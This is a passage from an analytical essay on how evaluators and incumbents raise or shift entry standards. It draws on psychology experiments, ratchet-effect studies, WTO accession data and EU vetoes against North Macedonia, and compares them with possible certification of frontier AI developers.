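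A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, people widened the category only if they had not already done the feedback round. This hints that practice on cases with known answers can have a lasting effect, although the experiment with dots did not show one.

Safety certifiers rarely get feedback of this kind. A certifier may well find out if it wrongly approves a dangerous system, but if it wrongly refuses a safe one, nobody deploys the system and the mistake stays hidden. Hearing mostly about its lenient errors seems likely to make the certifier even stricter. Lyu and colleagues told people about both kinds of error, so their results don't settle this. By contrast, people who check automated alerts usually learn when an alert was false, so they may come to overlook the rare real one.

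The colour result looks solid. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference paper, reports two more experiments that reproduced it, and two older theories of judgement predicted its size and timing. The claim that the widening is general is shakier. Albrecht and Spektor point to studies in which people widened their idea of an overweight body for women but not for men, which is hard to explain if the shift is an automatic response to rarity. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, part of an open-science project, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for replication with new data, and the project is still looking for collaborators.

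Automated graders may err in the opposite direction. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort items into two categories, then tested it on a mix in which one category was rare. It correctly classified only 61% of the rare items but nearly all the common ones. They note that models trained for overall accuracy generally lean towards the more common category. Results from such a small network are weak evidence of how a large language model would grade safety tests, but they are a reason not to assume that replacing human graders would simply remove the bias.

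Certifiers could at least check themselves for drift. They could mix old cases into the new ones, with the dates and verdicts removed, and see whether they now reject what they once passed. This would also help show whether a certifier would have made the same change if the applicant had been further from passing. Mixing in old cases might also reduce the drift. Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category shrank or removed the shift. In the example above, if the worst replies scored 200 instead of 100, the official's cut-off would fall only to 42.

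### Choosing criteria to fit a favourite

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen studied evaluators who, unlike the students judging blue dots, preferred one outcome, though they might not have admitted it. Participants considered a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which was which.

Participants tended to favour the man. They saw the candidates' strengths accurately, but then decided that the job required whichever strengths the man had. For a post as professor of women's studies, they tended to favour the woman. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

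Shifting criteria are harder to detect than a false statement about a candidate, because "a police chief needs to know the streets" and "a police chief needs an education" are both reasonable. A council that preferred one developer could likewise decide that secure data centres matter most if that developer had them, or that published safety research matters most if it had that instead. Either decision would look sound alone. The bias would show only if someone compared it with how the council had weighed the same criteria for other developers.

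The result depends on evaluators already having a preference. Attitudes to women in policing have changed since 2005, and evaluators without the preference would have nothing to justify. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can change criteria in this way than of how often they do.

Commitment worked here, although asking Levari's students to be consistent did not, perhaps because an evaluator who has put education first has a definite ranking to stick to. A student trying to keep "blue" constant has only a memory of earlier shades, and that memory may be what shifts. If so, listing and weighting criteria in advance should help against favouritism but do little about borderline cases, for which a certifier would need stored examples.

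Uhlmann and Cohen's participants also committed to their criteria before they knew who had which strengths. A certifier of frontier AI would have so few applicants that it would know each one's strengths in advance. It could choose criteria at the outset that suited its preferred applicant and still apply them consistently.

### How often people hide what they can do

Economists have tested in the laboratory how often the ratchet effect makes people hold back. Charness and colleagues had 159 French students play a simple game as either firms or highly able workers. Each firm rented its campus food stall to a worker. A third of the workers were highly able, and a computer played the rest. The firm could see how much its worker produced but not how able the worker was.

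In the first stage, an able worker earned 35 by producing a lot or 22.5 by holding back. The firm then set the rent for a second stage that lasted twice as long. An able worker could earn 70 in that stage at the low rent and 34 at the high rent. A worker who produced a lot and then paid the high rent could therefore earn 69 in total, compared with 92.5 for one who held back and then got the low rent.

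| Market | Able workers who held back in the first stage | Firms that charged the high rent after high output |
|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 61% | 92% |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 30% |
| Two workers for each firm | 12% | 94% |

In practice rounds with no second stage, able workers in the one-to-one market held back only 4% of the time, so the wish to avoid a higher rent explains most of the 61%. Holding back usually worked, since firms charged the high rent after only 12% of low outputs. Of the 14 able workers in that market, nine held back almost every time once they had some experience, and four never did.

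Competition stopped workers from hiding their ability in both of the other markets, but for different reasons. With two firms bidding, a worker who had revealed high ability could still get a low rent from at least one of them in 174 of 180 cases. With two workers for each firm, holding back no longer guaranteed a place in the second stage, so workers had little reason to do it. These workers revealed their ability, and firms still charged them the high rent.

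A restriction on AI might produce the same outcome if several developers competed for a few licences from a single certifier. They would have reason to show their best models, and the certifier could still use the results to raise the threshold. Developers would be protected from that only if they could choose their certifier, but then they might pick the most lenient one.

Earlier experiments found less hiding. Charness and colleagues report that in a 1998 study by Chaudhuri, most people showed their ability even when doing so put them at a disadvantage, possibly because the game was hard to follow. In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper and colleagues had students and managers in China play a game between planners and firms. The managers had dealt with real planners. Players learned to hide high productivity only gradually, and some never did. Paying players five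 times as much made strategic play more common at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and factories instead of abstract roles had the same effect on the managers.

### From the laboratory to an institution

Outside the laboratory, the ratchet effect can almost disappear. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) persuaded a company to randomly assign new warehouse workers to a bonus scheme in which working fast could lead to harder targets later (*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*). Among 1,294 new hires, the scheme reduced effort by 0.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to their model, fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5%. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the reduction was 1.0%.

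Money did motivate the workers, whose effort had risen by 12.5% when the company first added bonuses with fixed targets to the hourly wage. But most seem not to have noticed that working faster would make their later targets harder. When Abeler and colleagues asked warehouse workers online for the best strategy under a similar scheme, 19% mentioned the effect on future targets. With a simpler version of the scheme, 44% mentioned it, and people also held back more.

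AI developers are more like Cooper's managers than like these warehouse workers. They employ people to read the rules, would face the same certifier repeatedly, and could lose a great deal from a harder test. A complicated procedure might hide the ratchet from a busy employee, but probably not from a company whose next product depends on it.

It is less clear how the results about evaluators apply to a real certifier. The students judged alone, in a single sitting, with little at stake. Members of an expert panel argue with one another, write down their reasons and can look up last year's decisions, which might correct a drift that none of them would notice alone. But they might also persuade one another to adopt a stricter reading. High stakes could make them examine each case more carefully, but would also give any government behind them more reason to try to influence the result. Governments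 also choose who sits on such panels and can replace members whose standards they dislike.

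## Statistics on joining the World Trade Organization

Governments that apply to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) also face a panel that any existing member can join. The WTO admitted 38 economies this way between 1995 and 2024. It publishes the negotiating documents online, so researchers can count what the incumbents asked for.

### How a government joins

Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement lets a state or customs territory join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". The text, reprinted in the annex *WTO provisions on accession* of *A Handbook on Accession to the WTO* (2012), doesn't list those terms. *The WTO-Plus Obligations* (Gao and Zheng, 2017) points out that it doesn't limit them either. An applicant therefore has no fixed requirement it can claim to have met.

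*Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the steps for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). After a government applies, the WTO sets up a working party, which any interested WTO member may join. Working parties have had 17 to 62 members, with more for larger economies. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States have sat on all of them.

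The applicant then describes its trade laws and policies in a long memorandum, on average two years after applying. Members send written questions about it. When the first replies satisfy them, usually about a year later, the working party holds its first meeting. Members ask more questions after each meeting until both sides agree on what the applicant will change. Vanuatu and Samoa needed two meetings each, and Russia needed 31.

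Meanwhile, individual members negotiate with the applicant over tariffs and access for their service companies. The WTO's staff combine the resulting deals into one set of schedules, which goes to the full membership with the working party's report.

Article XII requires only a two-thirds majority to approve the terms. In practice, "all WTO members must agree", according to the WTO's *Accessions*. One member can therefore hold up an application. *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations* (Neumayer 2013) cites news reports that Georgia, which had joined only in 2000, threatened in 2006 to veto Russia's entry, and that a compromise with Georgia cleared the way in 2011.

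Questions from the working party can amount to demands. In Comoros, a small island state off East Africa, one state company had the sole right to import rice. Brotto and colleagues recount that members asked about this monopoly, and asked again after the first replies, until the government ended it by decree in June 2023. Comoros joined the WTO the next year.

In Viet Nam's accession talks, one answer led to the next question. In October 2003, members welcomed Viet Nam's simpler procedures for foreign investors and urged it to go further. A year later they asked for a timetable for ending all remaining discrimination between foreign and domestic investors. Viet Nam replied that a single investment law would go to its National Assembly in 2006. The Assembly passed the law in 2005, members asked more about it, and the government issued detailed rules in September 2006. By the time Viet Nam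 joined in 2007, it had answered 3,511 questions. These requests are hard to call goalpost-shifting because members had never said what would be enough.

### Obligations that older members don't have

A WTO-plus obligation is one that a new member accepts in its accession protocol (the treaty that admits it) and that goes beyond the agreements all members share. China's protocol has some of the best-known examples. Chemutai and Escaith (2017), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Economic Effects of WTO Accession*, list two among the commitments that most other entrants did not make:

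- The transitional product-specific safeguard mechanism allowed members to restrict imports of a Chinese product on weaker proof of harm than the ordinary rules require. It lasted for twelve years after China joined in 2001.
- Under the Transitional Review Mechanism, WTO bodies examined China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth.

The WTO's 128 original members did not have to pass such an examination. They became members automatically because they had belonged to its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to Brotto and colleagues, more than 60 members, largely former colonies and overseas territories, had joined GATT by notification, without promising any reforms.

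Gao and Zheng, in a book that the WTO published, deny that this creates two classes of membership. They argue that obligations were bound to differ because members negotiate each accession separately. They say that later entrants cannot expect the terms that earlier ones got, since trade law keeps developing. They also argue that members set WTO-plus obligations without discriminating. In their view, these obligations strengthen the system by filling gaps in its rules, for example on anti-dumping duties.

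Case-by-case negotiation explains why two entrants have different duties, but not why entrants have duties that the original members don't have. The argument about developing law is stronger, because a gap in the rules is a good reason to ask for something new. But a gap in the anti-dumping rules affects every exporter, and members filled it only for newcomers. The claim about discrimination is hard to reconcile with a safeguard that applied only to Chinese goods.

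The China terms have a stronger defence than the one Gao and Zheng offer. Members had a specific worry about a huge economy with many state-owned companies, and temporary protection may have persuaded them to admit it sooner. The protocol also set an end date for both mechanisms, so China knew when they would stop.

### Whether the terms got harder

Jones (2009), in *The Political Economy of WTO Accession*, compared the terms of each accession with the number of accessions completed before it. Later applicants waited longer, made more commitments on rules, and agreed to lower ceilings on their tariffs (bound tariffs). Jones suggests that members learned from each negotiation how to get more out of the next applicant.

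This is related to the ratchet effect, in which a party that reveals what it can do then faces a higher target. Under Jones's explanation, however, an applicant could face a higher target because of an earlier applicant's concession, even if it has not shown what it can do itself.

Brotto and colleagues give country-by-country figures for 32 of the economies that joined between 1996 and 2016. The medians and waiting times below come from those figures and allow a rough check.

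| | Joined 1996–2000 | Joined 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Economies | 12 | 20 |
| Questions answered, average | 554 | 1,379 |
| Working party meetings, average | 7 | 11 |
| Laws and regulations enacted, average | 68 | 185 |
| Commitments, average | 25 | 51 |
| Commitments, median | 26 | 37 |
| Years from application to entry, average | about 6 | about 12 |

A rival explanation, that the easy cases joined first, accounts for most of the doubling in commitments. The seven largest economies among the later entrants (China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Chinese Taipei, Viet Nam, Ukraine and Kazakhstan) accepted between 59 and 163 commitments each, and no early entrant was of comparable size. Without those seven, the later entrants average 31 commitments, only about a fifth more than the early entrants.

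Comparing similar economies gives a better idea of what remains.

| Group | Commitments of earlier entrants | Commitments of later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Small former Soviet economies | Kyrgyz Republic (1998) 29; Georgia (2000) 29; Moldova (2001) 28 | Armenia (2003) 39; Tajikistan (2013) 40 |
| Balkan economies | Croatia (2000) 27; Albania (2000) 29; North Macedonia (2003) 24 | Montenegro (2012) 35 |
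| Least-developed countries | Nepal (2004) 25; Cambodia (2004) 29; Cabo Verde (2008) 26 | Laos (2013) 26; Yemen (2014) 28; Liberia (2016) 31 |

Commitments rose by roughly a third in the first two groups. Armenia applied before the Kyrgyz Republic but joined five years later and accepted ten more commitments, although it answered fewer than half as many questions and enacted fewer laws. This looks more like requirements rising over time than Armenia being a harder case. But this is only one pair of countries, and a simple count gives a promise to publish regulations the same weight as a promise to privatise an industry.

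The six least-developed countries saw almost no increase. The WTO had guidelines on the accession of such countries by 2003, before any of the six joined, and the guidelines may have limited what members demanded. None of the 32 economies is a least-developed country that joined before the guidelines, so the figures can't show what members would have demanded without them.

A second rival explanation, that there were more trade rules to comply with, works well for the change from GATT to the WTO but can't explain much of the difference between 1998 and 2013. The WTO added agreements on services and intellectual property, whereas under GATT developing countries often had to do little more than promise to cap their tariffs, frequently at 50% or higher. But all 32 economies joined the WTO itself, and as Chemutai and Escaith note, entrants must accept its common agreements as a complete package.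 Members may still have come to read that package more strictly between 1998 and 2013.

Waiting time is the weakest evidence of the three. Of the 32 economies, 27 had applied by 1997. When most applicants start at about the same time, those who finish last have necessarily waited longest, even if nobody has changed the terms. Sorting by application date removes the trend almost entirely: the 27 waited 9.8 years on average, and the five that applied later waited 10.2. (These averages leave out everyone who is still waiting.)

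The rise in commitments is more troubling because most of the later entrants had applied before 1998. If members were raising their demands, they were raising them for governments that had already begun the work of joining. Hold-up would predict this, since those governments had more to lose by giving up. But the totals at entry don't show when members made each demand, so we can't tell from them whether members saved the hardest ones for the end.

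### Which members ask, and which applicants pay

Neumayer argues that members join a working party to delay the applicant or extract concessions from it. He analysed who had joined working parties since 1968, testing three kinds of trade interest. On his account, a member has more reason to join if trade with the applicant makes up a large share of its income, unless the two already have a preferential trade agreement. It also has more reason if both countries sell similar products in the same markets. It has less reason if both have trade agreements with the same large economies, because it then has less at stake.

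A member that trades heavily with an applicant could also join the accession talks for an innocent reason, to make sure the applicant will follow the rules. Joining is more suspicious when the member competes with the applicant for the same customers. A country that sells shirts to Europe gains little from checking another shirt exporter's customs law, but it benefits if that exporter's entry is delayed.

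*Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) compares the concessions made by eighteen recent entrants product by product, using customs codes that distinguish thousands of goods. Applicants had to open their markets more when those markets were more valuable to existing members' exporters.

In an ordinary round of trade talks, a country with a valuable market can offer access to it in exchange for access elsewhere. When a country applies to join the WTO, existing members do not lower their own tariffs in return for access to its market, so a valuable market instead gives them more concessions to ask for.

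Of these studies, Pelc's most directly addresses the objection about harder cases. He controlled for many characteristics of each country and for how much it protected each product before joining, so his comparison allows for the fact that an applicant with high tariffs on cars has further to cut. Because he studied differences between applicants, his results show that incumbents' interests shape the terms, but not that members learned to ask for more over time.

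Pelc also found that middle-income countries got the strictest terms. Members showed restraint towards the poorest applicants, which he attributes to established norms, and the richest had the expertise to bargain well. That skilled negotiators got easier terms suggests members were not simply asking each applicant to fix the faults in its trade policy. More democratic applicants opened their markets further overall but resisted harder in key industries.

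### Whether joining was worth it

An applicant might gladly accept late demands if meeting them made it richer. Brotto and colleagues estimate that negotiating entry raised annual growth by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

The study compared 150 economies from 1951 to 2019, excluding those that were already advanced. It tracked reform during a negotiation with an index that rises from 0 to 1 by the time of entry. The index for each year is the number of questions an applicant had answered so far, divided by the total it would eventually answer. A rise from 0 to 1 is associated with 2.7 percentage points of extra annual growth. Because the index averages 0.56 over a negotiation, the average extra growth during that period is about 1.5 points a year. Growth was also about 3.6 points a year higher after entry.

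The estimate of 2.7 points for the negotiating period is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Post-communist recovery is another plausible cause, since more than half of the 32 entrants were emerging from communist rule at around the time they applied. On average, these economies shrank by about 2% a year in the five years before applying and grew by about 3% a year in the five years after. Some of that recovery would have happened without the WTO. Brotto and colleagues attribute only about 30% of the improvement to the negotiations, and the effect disappears when they assign the index to randomly chosen countries or years. That counts against a worldwide trend as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a post-communist recovery that happened to coincide with the negotiations.

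Even if the 1.5-point estimate is right, it doesn't justify every demand made of applicants. An applicant could gain a lot from ending an import monopoly and nothing from answering another fifty questions. Economies that answered more questions than the median seem to have gained more, at 2.1 points against 0.8, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. The difference between recent entrants, which gained 2.2 points, and older ones, which gained 0.7, is clearer. Brotto and colleagues take this as a sign that later accessions involved deeper reforms, so a harder test may have helped applicants more.

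Brotto and colleagues also argue that applicants' own politics did not drive the study's results, because applicants had little control over the process. They write that existing members "dictate the requests for reforms as well as the timing of accession", and that the length of China's and Russia's negotiations depended mainly on members' interests. The best statistical case that accession helps applicants therefore rests partly on the claim that incumbents decide when negotiations end.

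### The queue in 2026

Entry has slowed since the period these studies cover. WITA (2021) counted 24 governments waiting to join and no new members since Afghanistan and Liberia in 2016. Comoros and Timor-Leste were the next to join, in 2024, and World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025* still lists them as recently acceded members.

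Uzbekistan applied in December 1994 and is still negotiating. Talks stopped for fifteen years and resumed in 2020, so the past year is a better measure of how demanding members have been than the 32 years since it applied. *JSTga aʼzo böliş* (2026), from the state news agency UZA, reports that Uzbekistan answered over 400 questions in connection with two working party meetings in 2026. After the second meeting, in July, it received over 150 more, according to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). By October the country had finished bilateral talks with 33 members.

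One remaining dispute is over farm subsidies. Existing WTO rules exempt small subsidies from limits, with a more generous exemption for developing countries. Uzbekistan wants to use the more generous exemption but still has to negotiate whether it can. In November, the WTO (2026) described agreement on agricultural support as key to finishing the accession.

Ethiopia launched its bid to join the WTO in 2003 and has reviewed more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). The WTO (2026) reports that Ethiopia had signed 11 of its 17 bilateral deals by that meeting in November. Its trade minister asked members to be pragmatic about the rest. The chair urged Ethiopia to press on with reforms, and members have until 8 December to send more questions. The next meeting has no date yet, and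 its timing depends on progress in the negotiations.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt AI development shares the two features that give WTO members their power. Its articles don't specify what would end the halt, just as Article XII doesn't specify the terms of entry, and either the United States or China could block a decision to loosen the halt. The WTO record suggests that incumbents with this much freedom ask for more when they have more to gain, and that they are most likely to show restraint where they have put it in writing, as they did for the least-developed countries.

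WTO members had dozens of negotiations in which to learn, as Jones describes, what they could get from applicants. A council overseeing AI might have only three or four, so this kind of learning would work differently. But if the first developer accepted an expensive form of monitoring, the second would still find it hard to refuse.

The main difference from AI restrictions is that WTO members openly bargain for their own benefit. A member can ask for lower tariffs on its exports without claiming that the request protects anyone, and it gets them only if the applicant joins. Most members therefore have a reason to finish the deal eventually. The exceptions are members that compete with the applicant for the same customers, and their situation is the closest to that of two governments racing to build the same technology.

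Safety conditions are not supposed to be bargained over, so self-interested demands are easier to condemn than they are in trade. They are also harder to find, because an incumbent has to present each one as a precaution. Pelc could compare tariff cuts on thousands of products with the interests of the members who wanted them. The equivalent for AI would be to check whether the developers that most threaten the incumbents' own companies face extra tests, after allowing for how dangerous each model is. With only a handful of developers, no statistical method could separate the effect of competitive threat from the effect of danger, so the evidence would have to come from the council's written reasons for each demand.

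## The record of EU accession conditions

Every year the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), publishes an assessment of each country seeking to join, but the member governments decide whether that country advances. Outsiders can therefore see when the governments hold back a country that the Commission found to have met the conditions.

### The Copenhagen criteria

EU leaders set the basic conditions at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU, and it must be able to take on the obligations of membership, chiefly by adopting the *acquis*, the body of EU law.

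The condition about EU law is the easiest to check, because an official can compare a candidate's rules on food labelling with the EU's. Nobody has defined how stable a candidate's institutions must be, or how much competition its economy must withstand. The requirement to protect minorities is especially vague, since the EU has few detailed laws of its own on the subject.

The leaders also called the EU's own capacity to absorb new members "an important consideration". A candidate can do nothing to meet this condition, and the governments that judge whether it is met are the ones that could meet it by reforming the EU. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)146* (2024) examines what a larger EU would mean for its values, policies, budget and governance. In a 2025 communication carried by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the Commission accepted that the EU "needs to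 be ready as well". The European Parliament has asked that a lack of internal reform not delay the entry of new members.

In October 2026, the Commission concluded that the EU could take in more members under its existing treaties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). When national leaders met the following week, their conclusions showed no change in their preparations for enlargement, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026). No procedure obliges the leaders to accept the Commission's view.

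EU leaders have lengthened the list of conditions since 1993, sometimes with good reason. In 1995 they asked candidates to have an administration able to apply EU law, because laws have little effect without officials to enforce them. After the Yugoslav wars, they required the Western Balkan countries to cooperate with their neighbours and with the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. They announced this requirement before any of those countries had applied.

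### The points at which one member can block

The EU's treaties require unanimity at the start and end of the accession process. The negotiating frameworks, which set the rules for each candidate's talks, require it in between. The talks cover EU law in chapters, most of them grouped into six clusters. Members vote on opening each cluster, on the benchmarks (specific tests) within it, and on closing each chapter.

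Subotić and Cvetanova's *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes* (2025) counts at least 49 such decisions, which gives the 27 members 1,323 chances to use a veto. *EU enlargement momentum risks falling victim to veto power* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts the number of veto points at over 150, presumably because it divides the process more finely. Members must also agree unanimously to make a country a candidate, and every national parliament must ratify its entry.

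If each of the 1,323 opportunities for a veto carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of one, a candidate would have only a 27% chance of finishing the process without a veto. Real vetoes cluster around particular disputes, so the odds would be better for a candidate on good terms with every member state and much worse for one with a hostile neighbour.

Serbia's accession talks show how an EU member can use a vote on one subject to press for change on another. By mid-2025 the Commission had found for four years running that Serbia met the benchmarks for opening the cluster on competitiveness and growth. Subotić and Cvetanova report that eight members, with about 11% of the EU's population, had blocked the opening. Some members pointed to democratic backsliding and to Serbia's failure to follow EU foreign policy. Both are legitimate concerns about a future member, but neither was a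 benchmark for that cluster.

### Why credibility matters

The External Incentives Model, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) set out in *Governance by Conditionality*, is the standard account of how candidate countries respond to accession conditions. Under this model, a government adopts EU rules if the reward it expects outweighs the domestic disadvantages of adopting them. It is more likely to adopt them when the conditions are clear, when the reward is large and comes soon, and when it believes what the EU says about who will get the reward. It is less likely to when powerful domestic groups would lose from the change.

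Delay alone can make the reward too small to justify the work. Suppose, as in the hold-up example, that entry is worth 10 and the required work costs 6. If the government discounts future benefits at 5% a year, entry in five years is worth about 7.8 today, but entry in thirteen years is worth only 5.3, which is less than the work costs even if entry is certain. Elected leaders may discount more steeply, since they take the political damage now and a successor may get the reward.

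Accession conditions work only if a candidate believes that it will get in if it complies and stay out if it doesn't. Changing the conditions partway through weakens the first belief, and admitting an unprepared candidate weakens the second. Either gives other candidates a reason to stop reforming.

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) tested part of this in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, which covers 36 countries from 1988 to 2004. EU demands for political reform had a strong effect on democracy when the EU offered membership in return, but no reliable effect when it offered only partnership or cooperation.

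In the Western Balkans, where the EU promised membership in 2003 but has since admitted only Croatia, compliance has become shallower. Richter and Wunsch (2020), in *Money, Power, Glory*, found that countries' progress on the EU's formal criteria no longer matched how democratic they were. They attributed much of this gap to state capture, in which ruling parties run public institutions for their own benefit. They argued that the accession process even helped such parties by bringing their leaders money, stronger executive powers and flattering summits.

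The political difficulty of complying also varies with the kind of demand. In *National Identity Matters*, Freyburg and Richter (2010) argued that governments do not simply weigh losses against gains when a condition conflicts with national identity. Their main example was Croatia's reluctance to hand over wartime generals, whom many Croats regarded as heroes.

These studies can't isolate the effect of falling credibility, because member states' loss of interest in a candidate is both a cause and a result of stalled reforms. North Macedonia gives a better view of this effect, because member states blocked it at several points when the Commission thought it was ready for the next step.

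### North Macedonia, step by step

North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005. Nowinowski's *Waiting for Godot*, a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, describes it and Croatia as the most advanced countries in the region at the time. Croatia joined the EU in 2013, while North Macedonia has yet to open its first cluster of negotiating chapters.

| Date | Event | Type of move |
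|---|---|---|
| Until 2018 | Greece blocks talks over the country's name | Added condition |
| June 2018 | The Prespa agreement settles the name | None; the applicant meets the condition |
| October 2019 | France blocks talks until the EU revises its accession method | Added condition, which only the EU can meet |
| November 2020 | Bulgaria blocks talks, saying the country has not carried out a 2017 treaty | Reinterpretation |
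| July 2022 | A new framework requires a constitutional amendment on Bulgarians | Added condition |
| July 2022 | A second protocol sets continuing duties on history, hate speech and archives | Added conditions; for archives, a raised threshold |
| 2026 | Bulgaria withholds its agreement to a plan for minorities | Existing condition; possibly reinterpretation |

Greece objected that the name "Macedonia" implied a claim to the northern Greek region of the same name. The Copenhagen criteria don't cover names, although Greece could present its demand as part of good relations with neighbours. Greece had at least raised the objection when the country became independent in 1991, long before it applied to join the EU. Greece also kept the country out of NATO, and that dispute reached the International Court of Justice.

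Under the Prespa agreement, the country changed its constitution to rename itself North Macedonia. Greece then lifted its block, and the country joined NATO in 2020. The condition was hard to meet, but anyone could see when the country had met it.

France blocked the opening of talks after North Macedonia had changed its name, a step it could hardly reverse. France wanted a different method for assessing reforms, including a way to reverse a candidate's progress toward membership if its reforms slid back. This argument applied to candidates in general, and the new method also covered others. Members endorsed the method and agreed to open talks in March 2020, so the delay lasted only about five months.

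In November, Bulgaria blocked the framework for those talks, saying that North Macedonia had not carried out the two countries' 2017 friendship treaty. The treaty refers to a "shared history" and set up a joint commission of historians. Vangelov (2026), in *Embedded Bilateralism and the Collapse of Rule-Based EU Enlargement*, argues that Bulgaria takes this phrase to mean that North Macedonia must adopt the Bulgarian account, in which Macedonian history before 1944 is Bulgarian history and the Macedonian language is a regional variant of Bulgarian. Other members knew of Bulgaria's position before they agreed to open talks, but Bulgaria set it out in 2019, two years after North Macedonia had signed the treaty.

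Under a deal the French government brokered in 2022, North Macedonia had to add Bulgarians to the peoples listed in its constitution before it could open the first cluster. Talks formally began that July, and the EU finished comparing the country's laws with its own in less than a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges North Macedonia to take pivotal step for membership talks* (2026). Officials can therefore say that talks began in 2022, while other accounts describe them as blocked.

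The second protocol, which Bulgaria and North Macedonia adopted alongside the deal, is harder to complete than the amendment. The historians must produce "clear" and "concrete" results, but the text doesn't define either word. They have met 38 times and have not been able to agree on the legacy of an eleventh-century archbishopric. Neither country can end their work alone, and many of the protocol's duties last until North Macedonia joins the EU. The Commission must report on these duties at every intergovernmental conference. Each conference needs unanimity, so Bulgaria can object at each one.

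North Macedonia's archives were already open to researchers, but the protocol now calls for "full", "unrestricted" and "timely" access without specifying how much access would be enough. Vangelov writes as a critic of Bulgaria, but Nowinowski, who covers both sides more fully, also finds that the deal set no clear method for judging whether North Macedonia has fulfilled it.

The government that accepted the deal could not win the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to amend the constitution. In 2024 it lost power to Hristijan Mickoski's party, which had campaigned against the deal. As prime minister, Mickoski has said he will amend the constitution if Bulgaria makes no further demands, and he wants the EU to guarantee that the amendment would be the last condition before talks move on.

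In September 2026 North Macedonia's prime minister proposed another form of protection. According to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026), parliament would pass the constitutional amendment, but it would take effect only after every member state had ratified the country's entry. That would solve the hold-up problem, because North Macedonia would not be bound by the amendment until the EU had done its part. But the 2022 terms require the amendment to be in force before the next steps, so the applicant is trying to move the condition.

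The two sides disagree on how many steps remain before the first cluster. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told Mickoski in October that there was "one key step". But the framework also requires an action plan on minority rights, and talks cannot proceed without it even if the constitution changes, according to *Софија го блокира Акцискиот план за малцинствата*, a report carried by TIME.mk. Mickoski said in June that 26 of the 27 members had informally cleared the plan, according to МКД.МК's *Акцискиот план за правата на малцинствата е пречка само за Бугарија* (2026). By October he was saying that all 27 had to accept it before work on the amendment could begin, according to Republika English's *The importance of the minority rights action plan* (2026). The plan was part of the 2022 terms, so it isn't a new condition. Whether Bulgaria is reinterpreting it depends on what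 Bulgaria objects to in the plan.

The Commission's annual report in November recorded no progress on the amendment, according to Republika English's *EU report finds progress in various areas* (2026). *ЕК* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Mediapool, attributes the standstill mainly to North Macedonia's unmet commitment. Euronews' *North Macedonia leader snaps over Bulgaria's demands* (2026) reports North Macedonia's complaint that Bulgaria's demand threatens a two-decade-old membership bid. In early December, Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026) described the action plan as a test of trust that comes before both the amendment and the first cluster.

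During the long wait, public support for joining fell from 80% in 2014 to 60% in 2023, then recovered to 71% in 2025, according to polls Nowinowski cites. He also reports that Mickoski's government has not carried out required rule-of-law reforms. This failure fits the External Incentives Model, but it also gives EU members a better reason to hesitate than they had in 2019.

### The case for Bulgaria

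Bulgaria can argue that it is insisting on existing agreements, not changing their terms, because North Macedonia's own governments signed the 2017 treaty and accepted the 2022 deal. Bulgaria's parliament voted unanimously in May 2025 against renegotiating the deal, and the main Bulgarian parties say they have no further claims.

The amendment also has some connection to the original criteria, which include the protection of minorities. Attackers have assaulted members of the Bulgarian minority in North Macedonia and vandalised their cultural clubs, and the authorities have banned some clubs. The constitution already names several other communities. The 2021 census counted only about 3,500 Bulgarians, or 0.2% of the population, but Bulgaria thinks this is far too low and notes that it has issued more than 216,000 passports to citizens of North Macedonia. (Most of those people probably wanted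 the right to work in the EU.)

Bulgaria has a practical reason to insist on the amendment early. It would lose its leverage once North Macedonia joined and gained its own veto. In 2008, Slovenia blocked Croatia's accession talks over a border dispute, and it lifted the block the next year when the two agreed to go to arbitration. Croatia joined in 2013 and withdrew from the arbitration in 2015, after recordings showed the Slovenian side privately discussing the case with an arbitrator. Croatia had grounds for leaving, but Slovenia could no longer use accession to press it to return to arbitration.

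A candidate's consent doesn't show that a demand was fair if a member state could block its accession until it agreed. Bulgaria's demand also fails the test of whether a standard binds the incumbent, because Bulgaria refuses to recognise its own Macedonian minority of about 1,100 people. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against Bulgaria over their treatment.

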